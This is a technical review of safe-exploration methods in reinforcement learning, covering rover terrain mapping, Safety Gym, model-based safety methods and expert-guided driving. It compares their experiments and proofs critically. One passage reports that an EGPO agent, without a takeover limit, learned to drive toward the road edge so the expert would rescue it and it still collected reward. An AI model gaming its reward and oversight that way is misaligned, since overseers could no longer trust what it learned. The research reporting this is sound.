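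Kosoy's agent has a similar weakness. If the advisor takes a risky action once without harm, the agent rules out every hypothesis under which the advisor would never take it, and the true hypothesis may be among them. Abbeel and Ng's agent is probably the least affected by a clumsy demonstration, because it learns how the helicopter responds to the controls instead of copying the teacher, but it never had a guarantee against crashing.

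The bounds count the expert's answers but not the time the expert must be on call. Availability matters most when the agent cannot wait. A rover can stand still until an answer arrives from Earth, but a car in traffic needs a driver who can take over within seconds. If a step lasts one second, a million steps take about 12 days, and Kosoy's 32 delegations could come at any moment in that period. The 2025 algorithm's 32,000 queries would come about every 30 seconds on average.

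Only some of these queries are urgent. In one dimension with two actions, the familiarity rule accounts for about 2,000 of them, plus those where the agent proposed a wrong action. The rest are random checks, and in a familiar state the agent carries out its own action whatever the answer is. A mentor could perhaps answer these later, although the proof assumes that answers arrive at once. But if the mentor misses 1% of the 2,000, the agent must act alone in 20 unfamiliar states, where there is no useful theoretical limit on the risk.

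SABRE's expert doesn't need to be available during episodes, provided that the agent has a safe policy to fall back on. Bennett and colleagues mention that this policy could also consist of an expert taking control. An expert would then have to be available during episodes, and the bound on labels doesn't count these interventions.

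## Experiments on simulated terrain

The proven bounds on certified expansion exceed a million steps for a map of 400 cells. Experiments on simulated terrain give a better idea of how many steps SafeMDP and its successors need in practice. Because the experimenters know the true height of every cell, they can check how much of the safe ground the agent found and whether it ever made an unsafe move. The agent gets no help from an expert, but it always knows where its actions lead or, if outcomes are random, how likely each one is.

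### What the parts of SafeMDP contribute

In 2016 Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a map of Martian terrain measuring 120 by 70 metres, divided into 8,400 squares. The rover started on fairly level ground at the top centre, with a hill it could not climb in the top right corner and a crater it could not leave in the bottom right. With 525 measurements, or one for every 16 squares, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the ground the rover could safely reach and never attempted an unsafe move. So few measurements were enough because the Gaussian process models heights as related over distances of about 14.5 metres, and each measurement therefore gives information about many squares.

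They gave four other strategies the same 525 measurements, but stopped a run at its first unsafe move:

- Without the returnability test, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next measurement and got stuck.
- Without the safety constraint, the planner relied on the transition map, which treats Mars as flat, and concluded that the rover could reach every square. Its route crossed the edge of the crater, and the rover eventually attempted an unsafe move.
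- A rover that chose its actions at random also attempted an unsafe move after some exploration.
- Without expanders, the rover measured wherever it was most uncertain inside the certified set. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the ground.

Safety alone therefore doesn't make exploration efficient. But this was a single map, so the 80% says little about how SafeMDP would do elsewhere.

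Most later experiments with deterministic moves don't test returnability. In their 2019 experiments, Turchetta and colleagues limited steepness in both directions, so the rover isn't allowed to drive down a slope that it couldn't climb. Every safe move can then be undone, so the rover can't get stuck in the crater.

### Fewer measurements or less driving

In 2019, Turchetta and colleagues compared three algorithms for finding a safe path to a goal. GoOSE explores only what the goal requires, while SafeMDP, the benchmark, explores without regard to the goal. SEO, from a 2018 paper by Wachi, Sui and two colleagues, is designed to limit travel but isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

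The first test used 800 artificial worlds, 100 for each of eight map sizes from 20 by 20 to 90 by 90 tiles. GoOSE needed 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP to find its first path. The second test used 64 scenarios on Martian terrain, with four start-goal pairs at each of 16 sites. These maps were 100 to 150 tiles wide, with 10-metre tiles. GoOSE's advantage was larger in this test. The table gives averages relative to SafeMDP.

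| Mars scenarios | SafeMDP | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements until the first path | 100% | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of travel | 100% | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 100% | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE takes the fewest measurements but travels about 18 times as far as SEO. If SafeMDP took 1,000 measurements and drove 100 steps for each, GoOSE would take 300 measurements and 12,700 steps, and SEO would take 384 measurements and 700 steps. GoOSE would save 84 measurements but add 12,000 steps, so it is more efficient only if one measurement takes more time or energy than about 143 steps. That might be true if the rover has to drill for each measurement, but not if it only reads a tilt sensor. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that GoOSE could give distant states a lower priority, which would reduce the driving.

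These counts exclude the data used to set up the Gaussian process. For each Martian map, Turchetta and colleagues first took 1,000 noisy measurements at random locations and used them to tune the model to the site. They point out that such data could come from satellite images. A rover could not collect the data itself without visiting places not yet known to be safe.

### When the ground is slippery

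In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) extend GoOSE to actions with random outcomes, such as when a rover skids. They assume that the agent knows the probability of each outcome. In their grid experiment, a command to go right works as intended 35% of the time. Otherwise the robot lands one cell above or below its target, with equal probability.

Randomness complicates both returning and arriving. Let $S$ be the set certified so far and $I$ the larger set of states that pass the constraint test. A state $x$ in $I$ has a possible way back if some action $a$, with random outcome $T(x,a)$, satisfies

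$$\Pr[T(x,a)\in S] > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[T(x,a)\in I] = 1.$$

The algorithm searches for states with an action that has some chance of reaching $S$ and no chance of leaving $I$. It adds these states to the target and repeats the search to find longer ways back. A robot returning to $S$ could still skid into a part of $I$ with no way back. The algorithm therefore discards every state without a way back, replaces $I$ with the remaining states, and starts again until there are no more states to discard. From any remaining state, the robot can eventually return with probability 1, though this may take a long time.

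To enter a new state, the robot also needs an action that might take it there and can't take it outside the remaining set. On this grid, it can't drive along a safe corridor one cell wide, because most attempts would end outside the corridor. If the corridor is three cells wide, it can drive down the middle and steer back after each skid. Skidding therefore shrinks the largest certifiable set, however many measurements the robot takes.

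Shinde and colleagues compared their method with a version of GoOSE that ignores randomness, except that it checks the next intended state before each move and replans if that state looks unsafe. A run ended when the robot reached the goal or broke the safety limit, but some robots got stuck and did neither.

| Setting | Method | Reached the goal | Broke the limit | Average states explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
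| Grid, 80 runs | Modified GoOSE | 35% | 65% | 564 |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% | 1,747 |
| Continuous positions, 425 runs | Modified GoOSE | 41.8% | 49.8% | 172 |
| | Modified GoOSE, relaxed | 48.2% | 51.3% | 180 |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% | 267 |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, relaxed | 88.5% | 9.9% | 321 |

The difference in safety on the grid is large, though 80 runs without a violation can't rule out a true violation rate of up to about 3.7% per run. The last column is harder to interpret because a robot can explore few states either when a violation ends the run early or when it finds the goal quickly. Shinde and colleagues treat a higher number as better because the robot stayed safe for longer. The baseline's average of 564 includes both kinds of short run, so comparing it with 1,747 doesn't show how many extra steps safety requires. Comparing only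 the runs in which both methods reached the goal would be more informative.

With continuous positions, the algorithm no longer checks for a way back, because keeping track of the sets would take too much computation. Some robots then got stuck, and about 23% of the standard runs ended with neither success nor violation. The relaxed version narrows its confidence intervals by 1% each time it runs out of targets, down to a minimum of 1.45 standard deviations on each side. Over 425 runs, this led to about 77 more successes and 13 more violations. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how serious a violation is. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the violations and failures to poorly chosen settings for the Gaussian process.

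Safe Stochastic Explorer also moves a robot arm across a table crowded with objects that look alike but differ in weight and balance. Tipping any object by more than 18 degrees is unsafe. The algorithm treats an object's reaction to a push as random because the reaction isn't known in advance. It records safety relative to each object's position, so old measurements remain useful after the object moves. In 55 simulated runs, the baseline reached the far side 20 times and broke the limit 28 times. Safe Stochastic Explorer reached the far side 45 times with two violations. When set to assume slightly more randomness, it reached the far side 42 times with no violations.

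The method succeeded on a real arm in both layouts that Shinde and colleagues tried, with weighted Pringles cans as the objects. The only hardware comparison was with an arm that went straight for the goal and knocked the cans over, so the trial shows that the method can work on hardware but not how efficient it is.

### Reward lost to exploration

An agent that earns reward as it goes loses some potential reward by exploring. Wachi and Sui measured this loss for SNO-MDP on a 40 by 30 grid of Martian terrain with randomly generated rewards. They report the total reward over an episode as a share of what an agent would earn if it knew all the rewards and safe states from the start.

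| Algorithm | Share of the reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP, early stopping weighted by the probability of safety | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP, early stopping with proof | 0.78 |
| SEO | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP, full exploration | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

No algorithm took an unsafe action. SafeMDP ignores reward when it explores, so its 0.34 roughly indicates what an agent earns while exploring. If SNO-MDP earns at that rate until it stops exploring and at the best possible rate afterwards, full exploration takes up about 77% of the episode. Early stopping reduces this to about a third. These are estimates, since Wachi and Sui don't report the number of steps. The share of reward lost to exploration also depends on the length of the episode, because the agent explores once and can then use what it has learned until the episode ends.

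A second test used an artificial grid of 20 by 20 cells, where the agent could also observe the safety and reward of neighbouring cells. This makes exploration considerably easier because the agent can check a cell before entering it. SNO-MDP reached the optimal reward, while SEO sometimes ended with a worse policy because it hadn't expanded the safe set far enough.

### Saving computing time

Murali and colleagues compared CoLSafe-MDP with the early-stopping version of SNO-MDP on a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, with a slope limit of 29 degrees. CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time, while SNO-MDP took 10.73 seconds. CoLSafe-MDP then earned a mean reward of 0.981, compared with 0.567 for SNO-MDP. CoLSafe-MDP had no constraint violations, while SNO-MDP had one during exploration.

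They also report that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 states and SNO-MDP 674, which they describe as nearly three times as many. But the 40 by 40 grid they describe has only 1,600 cells. They state that one-sixth of the grid is unsafe, so at most about 1,333 cells could be correctly certified, just under twice SNO-MDP's 674. They don't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the grid was larger than stated, or the 1,979 figure includes something other than distinct cells. Until they clarify this, the threefold advantage is not reliable evidence.

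The baseline may also be weaker than it should be. With early stopping, SNO-MDP is meant to leave some safe ground unexplored, so a small certified set isn't a failure in itself, but the low reward suggests that it stopped too soon. Murali and colleagues had to change the published settings to reproduce SNO-MDP's earlier results on an artificial grid, and they used their changed settings in the Mars experiment without adjusting them to the terrain.

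The computing times don't measure sample efficiency either. Murali and colleagues concede that CoLSafe-MDP needs more iterations, but they don't report the number of steps for their Mars experiments. If a rover takes five seconds to cross a cell, two extra moves cancel the ten seconds that CoLSafe-MDP saves in computation. On a slow onboard processor the saving could be much larger, and CoLSafe-MDP might be the better choice despite the extra driving.

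### How much of this the proofs cover

Most of these experiments used much smaller caution factors than the proofs require, so their lack of safety violations doesn't confirm the theorems. With a factor of 2, as in the SafeMDP and SNO-MDP experiments, a state whose lower bound lies exactly at the limit has about an 8% chance of being unsafe, even if the Gaussian process is accurate. The rovers probably stayed safe because most of the ground they crossed was well within the limit. In Murali and colleagues' Mars test, SNO-MDP used a more cautious factor of 4.1 and still violated the safety limit.

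CoLSafe-MDP may be an exception, because its proven error bound is small enough to use. With the settings that Murali and colleagues report, a single reading on level ground has an error of at most 0.35 in the tangent of the slope. The limit of 29 degrees corresponds to a tangent of 0.55, so the agent can certify everything within two cells from that one reading. On a slope of 20 degrees, it needs 47 readings to certify even the next cell. Above about 21.5 degrees, no number of readings is enough, even though ground is safe up to 29 degrees. The guarantee also assumes that the tangent changes by no more than 0.08 from one cell to the next. Murali and colleagues took this value from their artificial grid, and the proof doesn't apply to the Martian terrain if the tangent changes faster there.

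All these counts also depend on the agent knowing the map. An agent that had to learn where its actions lead would need more steps, and experiments on known maps can't show how many more.

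## Experiments in continuous control without an expert

The position and speed of a racing car or drone vary continuously, its actions are forces or steering angles, and its designers rarely know exactly what each action will do, so it has no transition map like the rover's. Researchers control such systems with deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network with thousands or millions of weights. The agent learns what is dangerous from experience, often over millions of steps and nearly always in simulation.

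Many of these experiments use Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei published in 2019 and researchers still used in 2026. In one task, a small robot drives to a goal among vases and marked hazard zones. According to Wendl and colleagues, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step inside a hazard zone, 1 for each step touching a vase, and another 1 when a vase moves too fast. The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode.

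As and colleagues trained their agents for 5 million steps, or 5,000 such episodes. An agent that stayed exactly at the limit would collect a total cost of 125,000 in that time, equivalent to 125,000 steps inside hazard zones.

### Penalties that grow with violations

The most common way to teach a model-free agent a cost limit is the Lagrangian method. It subtracts the excess cost from the reward, multiplied by a penalty weight $\lambda$ that changes during training:

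$$\max_\theta\; J_r(\theta) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\theta) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\big).$$

Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected reward and cost per episode for a policy with weights $\theta$, $d$ is the cost limit, $\hat J_c$ is the average cost in the latest batch of episodes, and $\eta$ is a step size. The agent improves its policy for the current $\lambda$, collects another batch and updates $\lambda$. If $\hat J_c$ exceeds $d$, $\lambda$ rises and the next policy update puts more weight on reducing cost. The virtual queue in Triple-Q works similarly.

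If $\lambda$ starts at zero, it can rise only when the agent exceeds the limit. Suppose the robot starts to stay within a limit of 25 once $\lambda$ reaches 2, and $\eta$ is 0.01. The excess cost, summed over all updates, then has to reach $2/0.01 = 200$. If the robot incurs a cost of 60 per episode, it exceeds the limit by 35, so $\lambda$ reaches 2 after six updates. At 30 episodes per update, that takes 180 episodes and a total cost of 10,800, which is 6,300 more than the limit allows.

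A larger $\eta$ shortens this phase but may make $\lambda$ overshoot. If it does, the robot becomes too cautious, $\lambda$ falls, and the cost rises above the limit again. Starting with a high $\lambda$ avoids the early violations only if someone knows roughly what value the task needs. If the initial value is far too high, the robot may learn to stand still.

To isolate the effect of the update rule, As and colleagues replaced the log-barrier method in their algorithm, ActSafe, with an augmented Lagrangian and kept the learned model and the initial data. The barrier version satisfied the constraint throughout learning, while the Lagrangian version violated it but earned slightly more reward. Even an agent that predicts its costs can therefore break the limit if its penalty grows too late.

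Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which dates from 2017, puts the limit into each update instead. From a batch of episodes with the current policy $\pi_k$, it estimates how the reward and cost would change for nearby policies, and solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \hat J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat J_c(\pi) \le d, \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The last condition keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to the old ones, because the estimates are reliable only near $\pi_k$. If no policy that close meets the limit, CPO takes a step that only reduces the cost.

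CPO doesn't have to wait for a penalty to grow, but it still has to enter unsafe states to learn about them. A policy network with random weights may well start above the cost limit, and the agent then needs batches of unsafe episodes to learn how to get below it. Later in training, a hazard that no policy has touched adds nothing to the estimated cost. If an update makes the robot turn left slightly more often and there is a hazard zone on the left, the estimate includes that zone only after the robot has driven into it.

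### Critics that predict failure

The two methods above judge whole policies by their average cost. A safety critic judges single actions. It is a network that estimates the probability $Q(s,a)$ that the agent will eventually fail if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. If $f(s')$ is 1 when the next state $s'$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, the critic learns to satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,f(s') + (1 - f(s'))\,\gamma\,Q(s',a')\,\big],$$

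with a discount factor $\gamma$ just below 1. The agent blocks any action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, say 0.1, and does something else instead.

If an agent has never failed, every $f$ in its data is zero. A critic can then satisfy the equation by predicting zero risk everywhere, in which case it blocks nothing. The critic needs examples of failure, and collecting them takes a lot of data when failures are rare. If an action fails 1% of the time, the agent has to try it about 1,000 times to see ten failures.

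Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2021) trains its safety critic in advance on recorded transitions that include violations. When the critic estimates that the risk is too high, a separate recovery policy takes control and steers the agent away from danger. The recorded violations still had to happen, perhaps in a simulator or under controlled conditions, but the agent does not have to repeat them where it will be used. Research on safety critics has produced strong results, including safe policies on real hardware, according to As and colleagues.

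A more informative safety signal reduces the number of failures an agent needs to learn from. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) uses a signal $h(s)$ that measures how close the agent is to failing and is positive only in failure states. In one task, a cart must balance a pole without leaving a track that extends 2.4 metres to either side. For the cart's position, $h$ is $-1$ at the centre, $-0.5$ at 1.2 metres and 0 at the end of the track. The agent therefore gets information from near misses that a yes-or-no failure signal would not provide.

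Their critic predicts the highest value that $h$ will reach, because a sum can hide a failure. Nine steps at $-0.5$ and one at $+0.2$ add up to $-4.3$, which looks safe, although the agent failed once. To learn the maximum instead, they train the critic $R$ towards the target

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s') + \gamma\,\max\!\big(h(s'),\,R(s',a')\big).$$

### Exploring with a pre-trained safety policy

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues give the agent two policies. A safety policy brings the system back to a calm state, such as an upright pole on a nearly motionless cart. A goal policy learns to reach whatever position the agent is assigned. They train the safety policy first, then leave it unchanged while the goal policy explores.

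The agent switches between the policies according to how many steps the safety policy would need to reach a calm state. The safety policy earns a reward of 1 for every step in a calm state, so its expected total reward $x$ gives this number:

$$T = \frac{\log\big((1-\gamma)\,x\big)}{\log\gamma}.$$

For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible total is 100, and a predicted total of 50 means that the calm state is about 69 steps away. The agent averages over the worst tenth of predicted outcomes. On the cart, the safety policy takes over when the result exceeds 70 steps and hands back control when it is below 30. The agent also treats a situation as maximally dangerous if the predicted highest $h$ is above $-0.1$.

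This second test is there because a neural network is a continuous function. The true number of steps jumps from finite to infinite between a state from which the pole can still be saved and a neighbouring one where it can't. The network smooths out this jump, so it may output a moderate number of steps for a pole that can no longer be saved.

| | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training in the simulator | 2 million steps | 2.5 million steps |
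| Exploration | 500,000 steps | 1 million steps |
| Runs | 12 | 9 |
| Most mistakes in any run | 27 | 7 |
| Goals reached | About 70% | Almost as many as the baseline |

A mistake is a state that ends the episode, such as a fallen pole or a drone that tilts more than 30 degrees. Some runs had no mistakes, and in the worst run on the cart, the agent made one about every 18,500 steps of exploration. The baseline combined soft actor-critic and hindsight experience replay, two standard learning methods that ignore safety. It made far more mistakes but reached about 98% of the goals on the cart.

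The cart's lower success rate is partly due to the safety margin. An $h$ of $-0.1$ corresponds to a position 2.16 metres from the centre, which is also where the farthest goals are, so the agent can hardly approach them without triggering the safety policy. Similarly, As and colleagues point out that safety filters can be added to any learning algorithm but can make its exploration arbitrarily poor.

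The two thresholds control how much risk the agent accepts. When Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues set both to 30 steps on the cart, the agent made no mistakes in any run but reached few goals. With both at 70, it reached more goals and made many more mistakes. Setting one to 70 and the other to 30 was the best compromise on the cart, but a similar gap made the drone less stable, and equal thresholds were safest there. A designer would therefore have to find the right thresholds for each system through trial runs, some of which would fail, and on a real drone those failures would be crashes.

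The quality of the pre-training mattered even more than the thresholds. On the cart, one of the four pre-trained safety policies made no mistakes in any of its three runs, while another made more than 25 in a run. Every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over. The agent had detected the danger, but too late for a policy with little practice in that situation to avoid the mistake.

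The safety policy learns without a model of the dynamics, but the method isn't strictly model-free, because pre-training requires a simulator that can restart from any state. Pre-training accounts for 80% of the agent's steps on the cart and 71% on the drone. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues don't count failures during pre-training, because they happen in simulation. If the agent failed once in every 1,000 steps, pre-training on the cart would include 2,000 failures, compared with at most 27 afterwards.

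### Learning only from safe actions

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) avoids violations altogether by restricting the training data. A behaviour policy $\mu$, which chooses its actions partly at random but never leaves the safe set, collects all the experience. The agent learns the value $Q$ of each action from this experience, and a penalty keeps its own policy close to $\mu$. In problems with this kind of penalty, the best policy has the form

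$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the penalty ties the policy to $\mu$.

Suppose $\mu$ brakes 90% of the time and turns 10% of the time, and the $Q$ value of turning is higher by $3\alpha$. The new policy then turns about 69% of the time. But an action that $\mu$ never takes still has probability zero, whatever its $Q$ value. The agent can therefore find the best behaviour among the actions that $\mu$ takes without a single unsafe step, but it never adds new actions to that set.

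On a standard cart-pole task, the method was safer than its baselines and earned competitive reward. However, it needs a safe and varied behaviour policy before learning starts, and *Safe-Support Q-Learning* leaves how to learn one to future work. For the rover, such a policy would already have to cover the safe ground. If it covers only a small part, the agent stays in that part however much data it collects.

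### What a learned model adds

Like SWEET, ActSafe evaluates a policy in a learned model before running it. The difficulty is that the model is least accurate in exactly the places the agent hasn't been. ActSafe measures this by training several networks on the same data. Where their predictions disagree, the model is uncertain. In its first phase, ActSafe ignores the task's reward and chooses the policy that will encounter the most disagreement, subject to a cautious cost limit:

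$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\sum_t \|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t) + \kappa\,\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\big) \le d.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the disagreement and $\kappa$ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose a policy has a predicted cost of 15, a total disagreement of 8 and $\kappa = 2$. Its cautious cost is 31, which exceeds a limit of 25. If data from other safe policies reduce the disagreement to 4, the cautious cost falls to 23 and the agent can use the policy, even though it has never run it before. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising the task's reward under the same kind of limit.

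ActSafe needs its caution to stay safe while learning. As and colleagues tested it for ten episodes each on a pendulum and a cart-pole, with a Gaussian process as the model. It incurred no safety cost during learning, but a version that relied on the model's average prediction did.

In Safety Gym, where the agent sees only camera images, As and colleagues compared ActSafe with CPO and two model-based methods. Each agent had 5 million steps, including a 200,000-step warm-up at the start in which it could collect data without penalty for unsafe behaviour. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the safety limit much less than the other methods. With a four-legged robot, it also earned more reward than CPO.

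This comparison shows what the two methods achieve with the same number of steps, but not how many more steps a model-free agent would need to match ActSafe. The difference can't be attributed to the model alone, because ActSafe also adds caution and a log barrier, and the version with a Lagrangian broke the limit despite having the same model. A fairer test of the model's value would give a model-free agent the same barrier and warm-up data. The absence of such a test matters because two of ActSafe's successors have so far been compared only with other model-based methods.

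The experiments also show that a safety constraint can reduce the number of samples needed. In a cart-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe explored enough in a million steps, while OPAX, a similar method with no safety constraint, did not. As and colleagues explain that ActSafe reached the rewarding states sooner because it had a smaller region to search. The constraint can help in this way only if the rewards lie inside the safe region. If the only route to the goal passes close to the safety limit, the constraint is more likely to slow the agent down.

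The theoretical bound on the number of episodes ActSafe needs is too large to help estimate these savings. It grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64. For episodes of 1,000 steps, the sixth-power factor alone is $10^{18}$.

### Starting from a cautious policy

Before each action, SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if it takes the action and its cautious prior policy then takes over. Suppose the limit is 25 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 15. If the estimate for the next action is 8, the total is 23 and the robot may go ahead. If the estimate is 12, the total is 27 and the prior policy acts instead. (The actual rule gives later costs slightly less weight.)

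The agent trains its own policy inside the learned model. A simulated run ends as soon as this rule would trigger the prior policy, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the prior policy when it can safely do better. In the experiments, the agent used the prior policy less and less often as training went on.

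Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks. They trained the prior policies in simulators whose physics differed from the final task, for instance in the length of a pole, and added extra caution to account for the difference. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on every task and performed at least as well as the other methods that did so. Every method had the same kind of learned model and the same prior policy, so the experiment compares ways of using a model but doesn't show how much worse the methods would do without one.

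The prior policy can also be trained on recorded data. For one Safety Gym task, Wendl and colleagues used 2 million recorded steps, the equivalent of 2,000 full episodes. That is ten times as many steps as ActSafe's warm-up, although they could come from an existing record.

In another experiment, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, which made it harder to find. SOOPER learned the task when it started from a policy trained on the larger goal. When it used this policy only as a fallback and learned a new one from scratch, it failed to converge within 200 episodes. A simple backup policy that brakes the robot kept the cost within the limit, but learning was slower than with SOOPER. The prior policy thus saves samples mainly because it already encodes roughly how to do the task.

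### Checking every policy against several models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single cautious estimate with $M$ sampled models of the dynamics, all compatible with the data. Its algorithm, SBSRL, runs a policy only if the policy's cost stays slightly below the limit in every model. The policy must also encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty, so the agent explores deliberately only when the most rewarding policy would fall short of that minimum. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet it.

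The proof requires at least one sampled model to be close to the real system, which can take a very large number of samples. Suppose the system has four state variables, and the bound's two constants are 2 for the complexity of the dynamics and 1 for how close the sample must be. The proof then guarantees only about a 1 in 163,000 chance that a random model is close enough, so 95% confidence takes about 490,000 models. Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their Gaussian process experiments and 5 with neural networks. They say that far fewer samples than the proof requires are enough in practice, but the neural network version has no formal guarantee.

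The experiments compared three ways of drawing the 30 models. None led to a violation on the pendulum, and only one exceeded the cost limit on the cart-pole, by a small amount. The reported mean and spread over its five runs are consistent with a single run exceeding the limit of 1.5 by about 0.13. The cart-pole agent started with recorded data, while the pendulum agent needed none.

SBSRL also learned the pendulum task faster than ActSafe, which spent its first three or five episodes only exploring. The difference is small and the task is easy, but the result shows that a separate exploration phase can require extra episodes.

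Vignola and colleagues ran SBSRL with neural networks 25 times on each of five tasks, using five different starting models per task. SBSRL never broke the safety limit, while MBPO, the model-based method it builds on, did so in some tasks because it doesn't account for uncertainty. The starting models were learned from data collected by a suboptimal and possibly unsafe policy, and SBSRL's count of zero violations excludes any that occurred during that collection.

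### A race car on real tyres

Both groups also trained a remote-controlled race car that takes 60 actions a second. It had to reach a goal behind a set of tyres without hitting them. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so a fast crash counted for much more than a light touch.

Wendl and colleagues started SOOPER with a policy from a physics simulator. Over five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled that policy's reward and kept the cost within the limit throughout learning. They then repeated the experiment with a prior policy trained on 25,000 real steps, which they estimated to be about ten minutes of driving. The car again improved and satisfied the constraint. But a policy from the simulator drove the car to collect those steps, so the second experiment also relied on a simulator.

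SBSRL also began with 25,000 real steps collected with a safe but suboptimal policy, then learned for 75 episodes in each of three repetitions. It stayed within the cost limit of 15, which allowed minor contact with the tyres, and earned more reward than the initial policy. A version that used only the average prediction of its networks had higher costs.

At 60 actions a second, the 5 million steps of a Safety Gym run would take about 23 hours of continuous driving, not counting the time spent returning the car to the start. The trials on the car took much less time, but only because the agent began with a working policy or enough data to train one. Neither group let a model-free method learn on the car, so the trials don't show how long such a method would take to learn or how often it would crash.

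### What the violation counts leave out

Turchetta and colleagues could compare the squares that the rover had explored on Martian terrain with the squares it could safely reach. Almost no continuous control papers report a comparable figure, because it would require knowing the full set of safe policies. Nobody knows that set for a network with 750,000 weights, the size As and colleagues used.

Reward is a poor measure of how much of the safe region a robot has explored. A robot can earn a high reward without going far from where it started, or explore widely and earn little because it hasn't yet learned the task. The percentage of goals reached in the experiments of Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues comes closer to measuring coverage, but it doesn't show why a goal was missed. The goal may be unsafe to reach, too close to the safety margin, or too hard for the current policy.

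A simulated violation also does no physical damage. When a simulated pole falls, the program starts a new episode at once, whereas a crashed drone may need someone to replace a rotor. This makes it easy to leave failures during pre-training, warm-up and tuning out of the count, and it makes a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode seem reasonable. If each of those steps were a collision that took a minute to repair, an agent exactly at the limit would cause about 2,080 hours of repairs over 5 million steps.

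## Experiments in driving and navigation with an expert in the loop

Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO) lets an expert take control of a simulated car before a crash, so the learning agent can practise in traffic without causing accidents. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares agents trained with and without the expert on the same roads for about the same number of steps. This is one of the most direct comparisons of expert-guided and expert-free learning. In the main experiment, however, the expert is a policy already trained by reinforcement learning, and the step count excludes that training.

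The simulator, MetaDrive, generates road networks with dense traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. The agent steers, accelerates and brakes. It earns reward for progress along its route and for reaching the destination, and each collision adds a safety cost of 1. It trains on 100 scenes and then drives alone on 50 new ones.

### How EGPO shares control

The expert policy gives a probability density $\mathcal{E}(a\mid s)$ for every action $a$ in state $s$, which is high for actions that the expert often takes. At each step the agent proposes an action, and a switch compares its density with a threshold $\eta$:

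$$\hat a = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \mathcal{E}(a\mid s)\ge\eta,\\ a^{E}\sim\mathcal{E}(\cdot\mid s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the expert usually steers slightly left in a bend. If the agent proposes to steer a little further left, the density is still high enough and the car takes the agent's action. If it proposes to steer right, the density is close to zero and the expert steers instead. With $\eta = 0$ the agent always drives, and EGPO becomes ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC). Performance fell as Peng and colleagues raised $\eta$ above 0.05, because the agent had less freedom to explore.

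The switch detects actions that are unusual for the expert, whether or not they are dangerous. It still worked better than a hand-written rule that gave the expert control whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. With that rule, the agent later reached its destination in 57% of test episodes, compared with 85% for the standard switch.

The agent learns from every step, whoever was driving. When the expert takes over, the data show what followed the expert's action but not what would have followed the agent's. The network that estimates the value $Q$ of each action could therefore overrate the rejected action. EGPO counters this by adding a term to the training loss:

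$$\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}^E,\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}^E,\,a\sim\mathcal{E}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

$\mathcal{B}^E$ contains the steps on which the expert drove, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. Minimising this term lowers the estimated value of the agent's actions in those states and raises the estimated value of the expert's actions. Without this term, test success fell from 85% to 80%.

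The agent also earns reward while the expert drives, so it can collect reward by acting dangerously and letting the expert take it to the destination. EGPO therefore counts the steps under expert control and limits them to 20 per episode of up to 1,500 steps. When Peng and colleagues removed this limit, the agent learned to drive straight toward the edge of the road. When tested without the expert, it failed every episode.

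A Lagrangian penalty enforces the limit on takeover steps. Its weight depends on the accumulated excess, as in the standard method, but also on the current excess and how fast that is changing. With the published settings, a current excess of 10 takeover steps immediately raises the weight by 50, and this increase disappears as soon as the excess does. The accumulated part grows by only 0.1 per update. When Peng and colleagues used the standard update instead, training became unstable and test success fell to 67%.

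They also prove a bound on the expected discounted number of unsafe steps during training. If the expert's chance of an unsafe action is at most $\epsilon$ in every state, the bound is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac1\eta+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K\Big),$$

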